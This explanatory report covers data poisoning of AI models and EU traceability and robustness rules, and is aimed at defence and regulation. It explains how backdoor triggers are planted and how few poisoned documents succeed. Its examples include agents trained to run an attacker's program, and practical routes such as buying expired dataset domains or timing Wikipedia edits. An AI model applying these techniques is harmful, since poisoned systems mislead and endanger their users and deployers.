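# Traceability Requirements and Robustness Standards Against Data Poisoning in AI

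## What data poisoning, traceability and robustness mean

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data that an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns from, or later looks up, so that the system behaves as an attacker wants. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a pre-trained model that other people then build into their products. Researchers devised the first known poisoning attack in 2006, against software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

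Traceability and robustness, two protections against data poisoning, are moving from good practice into law. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct what a system was made from, how its makers built it and what it did in use. Robustness is the ability to perform steadily despite errors, unusual inputs or interference, and lawmakers tend to pair it with cybersecurity. Traceability and robustness are connected because a developer who cannot tell where poisoned data came from will struggle to remove it.

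### How a model learns, and where an outsider can interfere

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values inside it, its parameters. Training sets those values. In supervised learning the developer has *n* examples, each an input *x* with a label *y* that gives the right answer, and an algorithm looks for the parameters θ that make the average error smallest:

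minimise over θ: (1/*n*) × Σ loss( f_θ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ )

Here f_θ(*x*) is the model's output, and the loss is a number that grows as the output gets further from the label. The procedure doesn't check whether labels are true. Anyone who contributes an example adds a term to the sum, and the algorithm fits planted examples the same way it fits legitimate ones.

Large language models are trained in stages. A developer first pre-trains a model on huge quantities of text, much of it from the internet, to predict the next word or piece of a word. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word is already there. Other organisations then fine-tune the model by continuing to train it on a smaller set of examples for their own task, which shifts the existing parameters. Finally, someone builds the model into a system, with software that feeds it inputs and standing instructions. Many systems add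 a retrieval store, a collection of documents from which a search component picks relevant passages and places them in the model's input. Changing the documents therefore changes the answers without any retraining. An agent, a system that acts in several steps, takes in the result of each action as new input, and some agents also keep notes from one task to the next.

An attacker can poison an AI system at every stage, from data collection to use. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need some 11 trillion tokens of text, which is more than any team of people could read. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a few of the listed domains and replace the content at those addresses. People who label data can corrupt it, including the many whom developers recruit to write example answers or rate a model's replies.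 A seller's staff, or an intruder in the seller's files, can tamper with purchased data. A downloaded model may already contain hidden behaviour when it is released. After training, anyone who can edit a document in the retrieval store or add a false note to an agent's memory can steer the output without changing the model's parameters.

Sources disagree on whether tampering with a retrieval store counts as data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for training data and treat instructions hidden in retrieved documents as a separate attack, indirect prompt injection. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, the 2024 regulation that sets product requirements for AI, also ties the term to the training data set, as the European Commission's *Article 15* page shows. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems (prEN 18282) from the European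 standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, extends the term to data that a system uses "during inference or retrieval processes". This wider definition seems more useful, because a forged policy document in a retrieval store may contain only a falsehood and no instruction, yet still mislead users as a forged training record would.

### An invented recruitment tool

A hypothetical firm sells employers a tool that scores job applications. To build it, the firm downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may copy, and fine-tunes it on 100,000 past applications, each labeled with a score. The firm gathered 80,000 itself and bought the other 20,000 from a supplier. Someone with access to the supplier's files plants 100 records among the 20,000. Each is an ordinary-looking application that contains the same phrase and is labeled with a high score. The planted records make up 0.1% of the training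 set and 0.5% of the supplier's share.

If the attack works, the finished tool ranks ordinary applicants sensibly but gives a higher rank to anyone whose application contains the phrase. The attacker can then sell the phrase to applicants. The phrase is a trigger, an input pattern that sets off a hidden behaviour called a backdoor.

One planted record in a thousand can matter even though the planted records have very little effect on the average error over all 100,000 applications. If the phrase is rare, they are nearly all the evidence the model gets about it, and no honest record contradicts them. Rarity also keeps the backdoor hidden, since a phrase that appeared in every tenth application would visibly distort the rankings. Experiments suggest that attackers can succeed by poisoning a fairly small portion of a dataset, though how small depends on the setting.

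NIST's catalogue classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The recruitment attacker has the two capabilities a backdoor requires. The attacker influences the training data by writing both the records and their labels, and influences the inputs at the time of use through applicants who type in the phrase. But the attacker knows neither the model nor the firm's own 80,000 records. If the firm had its own staff rescore everything it bought, the attacker would have to mount a clean-label attack, which works through the content of the records while somebody else assigns the labels. Vassilev and colleagues note that such attacks typically take more poisoned records, so relabelling would make the attack harder without ruling it out.

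### Adversarial examples and honest mistakes

An adversarial example is an input that someone alters to make an already trained model get it wrong. For instance, an applicant might find by trial and error an odd phrase that fools the scoring tool. To the employer, this would look the same as a trigger, since both involve a strange phrase and an inflated score. The remedy is different because a trigger relies on a weakness that somebody planted, while an adversarial example exploits one that training left by itself, so there is no planted record to find.

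Bad data also arrives without any attacker. If the supplier had mislabelled 100 applications through carelessness, the arithmetic would be the same. Careless errors usually scatter and pull the model in different directions, whereas planted records all pull one way. But a faulty import script can produce errors as regular as any attack, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that someone planted the records. Khaddaj and colleagues, whose work the NIST catalogue summarises, showed that without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, a professional title may raise an applicant's score for good reasons, and a learning algorithm would treat the planted phrase the same way.

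### What attackers want

Attackers who poison data have pursued three broad goals, and the goals differ most in how easily a developer notices.

| Goal | What it would look like in the recruitment tool | Does overall accuracy fall? |
|---|---|---|
| General degradation | Scores become unreliable for everybody | Yes, usually by a lot |
| Targeted errors | One named applicant, or applicants from one college, score too low | Barely |
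| Backdoor | Applications with the set phrase score too high | Barely, as long as the phrase is rare |

The earliest attacks aimed to degrade a model's overall performance. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues fed a spam filter junk messages stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. The crudest method is label flipping, in which the attacker gives ordinary examples the wrong labels. It may require altering a large percentage of the training set. Developers can usually detect degradation attacks by watching standard performance measures, because the attacker wants those measures to fall.

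Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few chosen cases, or on a whole subgroup, and needs no trigger. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against", and cite a proof that any defence against subgroup attacks has limits.

Backdoors came to prominence in 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed those images' labels. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to the attacker's chosen class. Later work used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors, and the errors they cause can even be counted as correct. If the recruitment firm sets aside a tenth of its 100,000 records as a test set, about ten planted records will land there with their false labels, and the model's inflated scores for them will match those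 labels.

The documented real cases are cruder than the laboratory ones. In 2016, users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. Spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's filter, and someone submitted doctored samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify a family of ransomware. All three systems kept learning from whatever the public sent in. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, and none of their real cases involves a purchased dataset. The recruitment attack is therefore an extrapolation from experiments, though a modest one given how much data and how many models now change hands.

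### Robustness and cybersecurity

Machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" to mean the ability to withstand attacks, as does the NIST catalogue. European law distinguishes robustness from cybersecurity. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's use, outputs or performance, including through data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise interprets robustness as concerning unintended causes and cybersecurity as concerning deliberate ones.

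So the supplier's 100 careless labels would be a matter of robustness, and the 100 planted ones a matter of cybersecurity. When the firm discovers the odd scores, though, it does not know whether the labels were careless or planted, so its first steps have to be the same in both cases.

### Who has to comply, and with what

The Act assigns duties by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as one that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. It defines a deployer as one that uses a system under its own authority for anything other than a personal, non-professional purpose. The recruitment firm is a provider, and the employers who buy its tool are deployers. If the firm screened its own job applicants with the tool, it would be both. The seller of the 20,000 records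 is neither, and the Act's list of "operators" includes importers and distributors but not data suppliers. The duty to protect the system against data poisoning therefore falls on the firm, even though it may not know who poisoned the data.

The Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems, a legal category defined largely by use. *Annex III* lists such uses, including credit scoring, border control and, in point 4(a), tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. In its examples, the European Commission treats a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk even if recruiters may override it, because the ranking is still the main input to their decision. A program that only schedules interviews is not high-risk. The examples come from draft guidelines and are not exhaustive, as the law firm DLA Piper points out in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*,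 but the invented tool closely resembles the high-risk ones.

Principles, laws and standards all bear on the firm, but with very different force. A principle states an aim, such as that AI should be technically robust, and nobody can fine the firm for falling short of it. Laws are binding, and the AI Act turns some of the principles it recites into duties for high-risk systems, though a duty to reach an "appropriate" level leaves much for an engineer to work out. A standard helps with this by supplying definitions, measures and tests, and following one is generally voluntary. Under EU law, however, if a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the Commission's request and then cited in the EU's Official Journal, its product is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The draft from CEN-CENELEC does not have that status. According to its cover, it is not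 yet a European Standard and may change without notice. NIST's catalogue is also voluntary guidance and disclaims any legal force.

### Two kinds of record

"Traceability" also has two senses, which are easily confused. The first concerns which datasets and models went into a system, who supplied them and what changes they went through. The recorded origin and changes of a dataset or model are its provenance. The second sense concerns what the system did once it was running. *Article 12* of the Act, which will apply to recruitment tools from December 2027, uses this second sense. It requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, to provide "traceability of the functioning" of the system. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes a companion draft standard that covers the same kind of logging.

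The recruitment firm needs both. Suppose an employer complains that a plainly weak candidate ranked near the top. If the event log keeps enough detail, the firm can use it to find that application, its score and the version of the model that produced it. The firm can then find other inflated scores and notice that the applications share a phrase. It can also identify which competitions the phrase may have distorted, and so which rejected applicants deserve a second look. But it cannot learn from the log why the phrase has any effect.

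The firm has to go back to the training data for that. A search for the phrase turns up the 100 records, and if the firm noted the source of each record, it can see that all of them came from the supplier. The same person may have planted other phrases that nobody has noticed, and the firm can now look for them in the supplier's 20,000 records instead of all 100,000, or drop the supplier's records entirely. Without source notes, the firm can delete the records it found but has to hope there are no others.

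Deleting the planted records does not repair the tool, because training on them has already changed its parameters. The surest remedy is to start again from the downloaded model and fine-tune it on clean data, which works only if the downloaded model is clean. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors in pre-trained models survived later fine-tuning, and even additional safety training. If the firm searches the training data and finds no trace of the phrase, it will suspect the downloaded model and want to know exactly which file it downloaded, from whom, and whether anyone altered it on the way.

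## How little poisoned data an attack needs

In the invented recruitment tool example, the attacker plants one record in every thousand. Researchers long measured poisoning this way, as a share of the training data, and a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of a language model's training data. For a model trained on hundreds of billions of words, that is hundreds of millions of words, so the threat seemed to shrink as models grew. An October 2025 study by the AI developer Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, gave reason to doubt that. It found that an attacker needed roughly the same number of documents however large the dataset was.

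### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in that text. They also tried half and double the usual amount of data for the two smallest sizes, and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

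The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. An attacker might use such a backdoor to stop models from reading certain web pages, by placing the phrase on them. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pre-training. They used perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

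With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The backdoor also tended to appear after a model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between. "Near-constant" is a fair description, though slightly generous for 250 documents. Anthropic's charts show the four sizes moving almost together with 500 documents, but with 250 the smallest model learned the backdoor later and more weakly than the others.

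The team ran a second set of experiments to test whether the finding was specific to gibberish. They resumed pre-training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when the team packed many into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. The team suspects that the number of adjustments involving poison matters, but did not establish this.

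### Fine-tuning, and the recruitment tool's 100 records

Souly and colleagues also ran experiments on fine-tuning, the stage at which the recruitment firm trains a model that somebody else pre-trained. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the backdoor needed. They then planted the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors planted during fine-tuning, describes a similar pattern in earlier work, where a few tens of poisoned examples were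 often enough.

A formula that the team fitted to the GPT-3.5 Turbo results shows how weak the effect of dataset size is. With *k* poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*:

attack success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*)

Each extra poisoned example makes the outer exponent 10% smaller, and as that exponent approaches zero, the success rate approaches 100% for any *n*. On this curve, an attacker facing a dataset 100 times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples to achieve the same success rate. The team warns that many other formulas would fit about as well, so the curve only describes the tested range.

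The firm's 100 planted records among 100,000 are therefore within the range where such attacks worked. If the firm collected another 900,000 honest applications, the poisoned share would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%, but the backdoor would probably survive. The number of records an attacker needs does depend on the training settings. In one GPT-3.5 Turbo test, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters, reduced the number required for 80% success from 90 to 20. None of these experiments used a model that scores job applicants, so the figure of 100 in the invented case is plausible but untested.

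### What a constant count does to a percentage limit

Diluting the poisoned data with clean text probably fails because the trigger, like the phrase in the recruitment records, is so rare that the added text doesn't contradict it. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution that occurs.

The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. If a regulator or a developer's own policy capped poison at 0.001% of the training data, the cap would allow that many poisoned tokens in any dataset of 42 billion tokens or more.

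| | 600-million-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| 250 poisoned documents as a share of it | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Poison that a 0.001% limit would allow | 120,000 tokens, or about 70 documents | 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,550 documents |

The limit protects the smaller model because it allows only 70 poisoned documents, and attacks with 100 failed in the experiments. For the larger model, the same limit allows six times the number that succeeded, so its developer could comply and still be vulnerable.

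Spot checks also weaken as a dataset grows. If the recruitment firm inspects 1,000 randomly chosen records out of 100,000, it has about a 63% chance of drawing at least one of the 100 planted ones. If the dataset grows to a million records and the attacker still plants 100, a check of 1,000 records has only about a 10% chance. In either case, the inspector would still have to recognise the planted record as suspicious. It would be more useful for the firm to work out how many records any one outsider could have written. The supplier could have written 20,000, which is far above the danger level at any dataset size.

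The share of poisoned data still matters when an attacker wants to make a model worse overall. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a controlled share ε of the tokens in pre-training runs and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The increase in error roughly followed a power law, *C* × ε^*a*, in which *C* and *a* changed with model size and training time. The error curve is flat at a well-trained model's optimum, so a small parameter shift proportional to ε should raise the error in proportion to ε², making *a* equal to 2. Surprisingly, the measured exponents were not whole numbers. The paper's proposed explanation is that clean data carry much of their information in rare examples, which breaks the smoothness this argument assumes. The experiments contain no triggers, so the results don't conflict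 with the constant count for backdoors, which doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

### Larger models and more harmful behaviour

The 250-document result was soon cited outside the research literature. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by many governments, cites it as evidence against the idea that larger datasets dilute poison. Some accounts overstate the result. *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, an ExecutiveGov article for US defence contractors, says that 250 documents can open a backdoor in a model "of any size". The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and today's leading models are far larger.

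*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises a second objection: producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and the study does not prove that 250 documents could install such a complex policy in a frontier model. Souly and colleagues also left open whether more complex behaviours need more poison, and whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

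The paper's own evidence on further clean training was mixed, but mostly encouraging for defenders. The German backdoor in Pythia weakened slowly as pre-training continued on clean data, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. In the Llama experiments, when all the poisoned examples came first and 100,000 clean ones followed, the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero. The team also tested examples that corrected the behaviour directly, by answering German questions in English. Around 100 of them cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and a similar test almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. But those examples targeted the exact behaviour the team had planted, and a developer who doesn't know what behaviour an attacker chose could include the right corrections only by luck.

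*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour through to a finished product. Hu, Hu and colleagues pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Clean training then turned each model into an agent able to run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to get the agent to read. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would occur on that company's own machines without the attacker doing anything.

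With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. Clean training made almost no difference after its first stage. The poisoned models matched clean ones on ordinary tests and practically never issued the command without the trigger, so a developer who tested only normal use would have seen nothing wrong. Poisoned documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose worked much better than documents imitating a conversation with an agent, so filters that look for such conversations would miss the more effective documents.

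The quantities in that experiment are much less alarming than its headline. At 0.1%, the attacker supplies about half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, though only with the rare string and in single runs, and success fell from 20% to about 1%. The smallest amount was 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens, which is slightly more text than the 250 documents in the gibberish study. It produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. A similar volume of poison therefore reliably made raw models produce gibberish but rarely made a finished agent take a harmful action. The studies differed in both the behaviour and the later training, so comparing them can't show which difference made the attack harder. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, and they expect the same at production scale, but the largest model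 they trained was smaller than two of the four sizes in the 2025 study.

### False medical claims

A model trained on false statements can harm anyone who asks the right question, without the trigger that a backdoor needs. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of poisoning by replacing a small part of The Pile, a widely used public collection of training text, with medical misinformation. They then compared models trained on the altered text with clean models. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens was enough to make a model more likely to repeat medical errors. In a report to referring doctors, the hospital system NYU Langone described the increase in the risk of medical harm as significant. The corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital could not have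 used those benchmarks to tell them apart.

The study's figure is a share of the dataset, while the 250-document result is a count. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens. The same million tokens might do less harm in a dataset ten times larger, because genuine medical writing in the data can counter the false claims. The Pile contains a good deal of this writing, mostly from PubMed Central and PubMed Abstracts, and it contradicts false claims about treatments, whereas nothing contradicts a made-up trigger. However, the study's supplement shows that terms for depression, strokes and blood pressure appear very often in The Pile, while the names of particular medicines are among the rarest. Little of the data would therefore contradict a false claim about an obscure drug.

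### Getting the poison into the dataset

All these experiments assume that the attacker's text is already in the training data. Anthropic regards getting it there as the attacker's real constraint, and points out that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page is included could make that page longer. Carlini and colleagues had examined this step two years earlier, when most poisoning research assumed that attackers could do it.

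*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks. In the first, split-view poisoning, an attacker buys expired domains that appear in datasets distributed only as lists of web addresses, so that developers download something other than what the list's compiler saw. For $60, an attacker could have controlled about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million captioned images. The team bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets, logged the requests without serving any content, and counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned. In a simulation on the team's own copy of LAION-400M, altering 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, changed a model's classification of a chosen image 60% of the time.

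The second method, frontrunning, involved Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and the timing of those snapshots was predictable. An edit made shortly before a snapshot could remain in that copy permanently, even if an editor removed it from the live site an hour later. Using past editing records, and without changing any articles, the team estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The median for the other languages they examined was 8.2%. They concede that limits on editing speed and bans on offending IP addresses would keep a real attacker well below these figures. After the team warned them, the maintainers of six image datasets began publishing hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed.

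Neither route works well against the general web crawls that supply most of a language model's text, because an attacker cannot tell which pages a developer will keep. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds that text posted in public comment sections would be kept. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages in a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In a simulation, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion of a page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the quality filters of an open dataset. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned ones, which is feasible with automated posting.

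That calculation takes its target from the 2025 study and probably overstates how easy the attack would be. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 poisoned comments would contain far less poisoned text. They also assume that websites' spam defences would not stop the posts. When they trained small models on comments that praised one company over a rival, the models' preferences shifted by about 19 percentage points at a poison share of 0.1%, before any instruction training. After the models were trained on clean data to follow instructions, the shift shrank to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. Larger models therefore retained less of the effect, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found for agents. Because the behaviours tested were so different and the models so small, it would be rash to extend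 either trend to a commercial system.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Real attacks are much less documented in public than experimental ones. There are recorded attacks on Tay, Gmail's filter and VirusTotal, which all learned from public input as they ran, but no comparable attack on the training data of a large commercial language model is on public record.

The Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites and social media accounts, is the nearest candidate for a real poisoning attack. ExecutiveGov cites a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that describes a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. It also cites follow-up work by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which found popular chatbots citing the network's sites. This is good evidence of an attempt, and of some success in reaching users, but weak evidence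 of poisoned training, because many chatbots search the web before answering and one that cites a page has most likely just retrieved it. The case might still count as data poisoning under the draft European standard, whose wider definition includes the material a system looks up. To show that the propaganda had changed the models themselves, researchers would need to find the same claims in answers given with web search switched off.

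Other attempts come from people who object to AI companies using their work. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a loose movement that wants to fill the internet with misleading material, and artists who use Nightshade, a tool that subtly alters images so that models learn the wrong thing from them. The article names no commercial model that the movement or Nightshade has damaged, and notes that companies filter and review their data before training. It suggests that the specialised systems of hospitals and banks may be easier targets because they often rely on narrower datasets and fewer checks, a description that also fits the recruitment tool.

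Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used their expired-domain attack by searching two image datasets for domains that had changed owner and now served different pictures. They found one, which belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. This is reassuring about one method in two datasets up to 2022. It is very little evidence about language models, because few developers publish their training data and a backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger.

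## How the European Union turns principles into enforceable requirements

In April 2019, more than six years before the 250-document experiment, the High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The European Commission had appointed the group's members from universities, companies and civil society. The guidelines list technical robustness as one of seven requirements and give data poisoning as an example of an attack that systems should resist. Under transparency, the group wanted developers to document the datasets and processes behind a system's decisions, including how they gathered and labelled the data, "to the best possible standard". Companies did not have to answer the group's self-assessment questions, and nobody would check whether they had.

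The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles a month later and updated them in 2024. They call for AI systems that are "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", and for traceability of "datasets, processes and decisions". The 2019 version placed traceability under robustness and security, and the 2024 version moved it to accountability. Both placements make sense because the records that help the recruitment firm find the planted applications would also help an outsider judge whether the firm had been careless.

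The AI Act, in force since August 2024, backs similar aims with penalties. Providers of high-risk systems have duties about datasets under Article 10, event logs under Article 12, and robustness and cybersecurity under Article 15. Lawmakers deliberately didn't specify how many suspicious records are too many or how to test for a backdoor. Since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. A law that prescribed one detection method would need amending whenever attackers found a way around it.

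### Requesting and drafting a standard

The Commission begins by sending a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are Europe's national standards organisations. It sent the first request on AI, M/593, in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), M/613, replaced it. Of the ten topics in M/613, dataset governance, logging, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management matter most for data poisoning. Each standard must include an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act and lists any relevant requirement it leaves out, so a provider can see which parts of the Act the standard's legal benefit covers.

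The standards must also reflect the "state of the art", which the Commission defined in M/613 as accepted good practice. That need not include research "still in an experimental stage", since it would be unreasonable to hold the recruitment firm to a defence that works only in a laboratory. But this definition means that standards will probably lag behind the attacks. The finding that a near-constant number of documents can plant a backdoor, across training sets of different sizes, dates from October 2025, and a drafter could still argue that limiting the percentage of poisoned data is settled practice.

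CEN and CENELEC gave the drafting to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, seven of its officials were observers, who could attend meetings and explain the law but not vote or write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

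JTC 21 couldn't adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as it stood. The Commission compared it with the Act and concluded that the two define risk differently and give the management system different purposes. If the recruitment firm already followed ISO/IEC 42001, it might be able to reuse some of its paperwork, but it would gain no presumption of conformity.

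### Enquiry, review and citation

Once a draft is ready, CEN-CENELEC opens a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national member. The members then normally hold a formal vote, and the text becomes a European Standard. Becoming a European Standard does not by itself give the text legal effect under the AI Act. The Commission still has to review the standard against the law and its own request, using a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Among other things, requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests must be reproducible.

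Tests for backdoors don't meet the second condition well, because they may depend on trying the right trigger, which only the attacker knows. Checking a downloaded file against its published hash, by contrast, gives the same answer every time. A standard that passes the checklist is therefore likely to rely more on checks of data and files than on tests of the finished model.

If the Commission approves the standard, it cites the standard in the Official Journal and the presumption of conformity begins. The Commission says this shifts the burden of proof, because public authorities then have to disprove conformity. If the recruitment firm had followed a cited dataset standard, the 100 planted records might still have got through, but an authority could not treat the backdoor itself as proof of a breach. It would have to show that the firm's handling of data fell short of the Act despite the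 standard. Governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard they consider too weak, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to complete this process.

| Step | Who acts | When it happened for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Standardisation request | European Commission | May 2023, replaced June 2025 |
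| Drafting | JTC 21 | Until autumn 2025 |
| Public enquiry | Anyone, through national standards bodies | From late 2025 |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Closed 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption as a European Standard | CEN-CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Review and citation | European Commission | Cited 14 October 2026 |

The last two dates come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. EN 18286 describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems over their life cycle, including governance and documentation. It changes rather little for data poisoning, because the presumption covers Article 17, the duty to have a quality management system, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) lists data quality and cybersecurity among the standard's subjects, but a firm that follows EN 18286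 still has to show separately that its datasets, logs and defences meet the Act.

JTC 21 has been drafting standards for those duties: prEN 18229-1 (logging), prEN 18284 (datasets), prEN 18229-2 (robustness) and prEN 18282 (cybersecurity). The Commission has not cited any of them, so none gives a presumption of conformity. EN 18286 took roughly a year from the start of its public enquiry to its citation, including about three months for the last step. At that pace, a draft would have to enter its enquiry by around the start of 2027 for the Commission to cite it before the rules for recruitment tools apply, and providers would then have almost no time to implement it. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may need to extend it or issue a new request for whatever JTC 21 has not delivered.

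### The new dates

The missing standards were one of the main reasons the EU postponed the high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. In the preamble, lawmakers also cite delays in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the Act.

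In November 2025, the Commission first proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of support tools such as harmonised standards, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Parliament and the Council set fixed dates instead. Providers can now plan around those dates, but they must comply on time even if JTC 21 hasn't finished the standards.

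The requirements will not apply to every system on those dates. A high-risk system lawfully put on the market before the relevant date must meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The same exemption covers copies of the same type and model that the provider sells later. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. So if the recruitment firm starts selling its tool to private employers in early 2027 and does not change the design, the Act's rules on datasets, logs and cybersecurity will not apply to the tool.

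It is unclear whether retraining a tool to remove a backdoor would count as a significant change of design. If it did, a firm that discovered the planted phrase would have a reason to block only that phrase instead of retraining the model.

### Complying without a standard

Harmonised standards stay voluntary even after the Commission cites them. A provider that applies none of them must still comply with the Act, and its technical documentation must demonstrate this and describe in detail the solutions it chose instead. The recruitment firm would have to write down how it screens the 20,000 purchased records, which attacks the screening is meant to stop, and why it regards the result as "appropriate" for a tool that affects people's chances of a job. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must supply.

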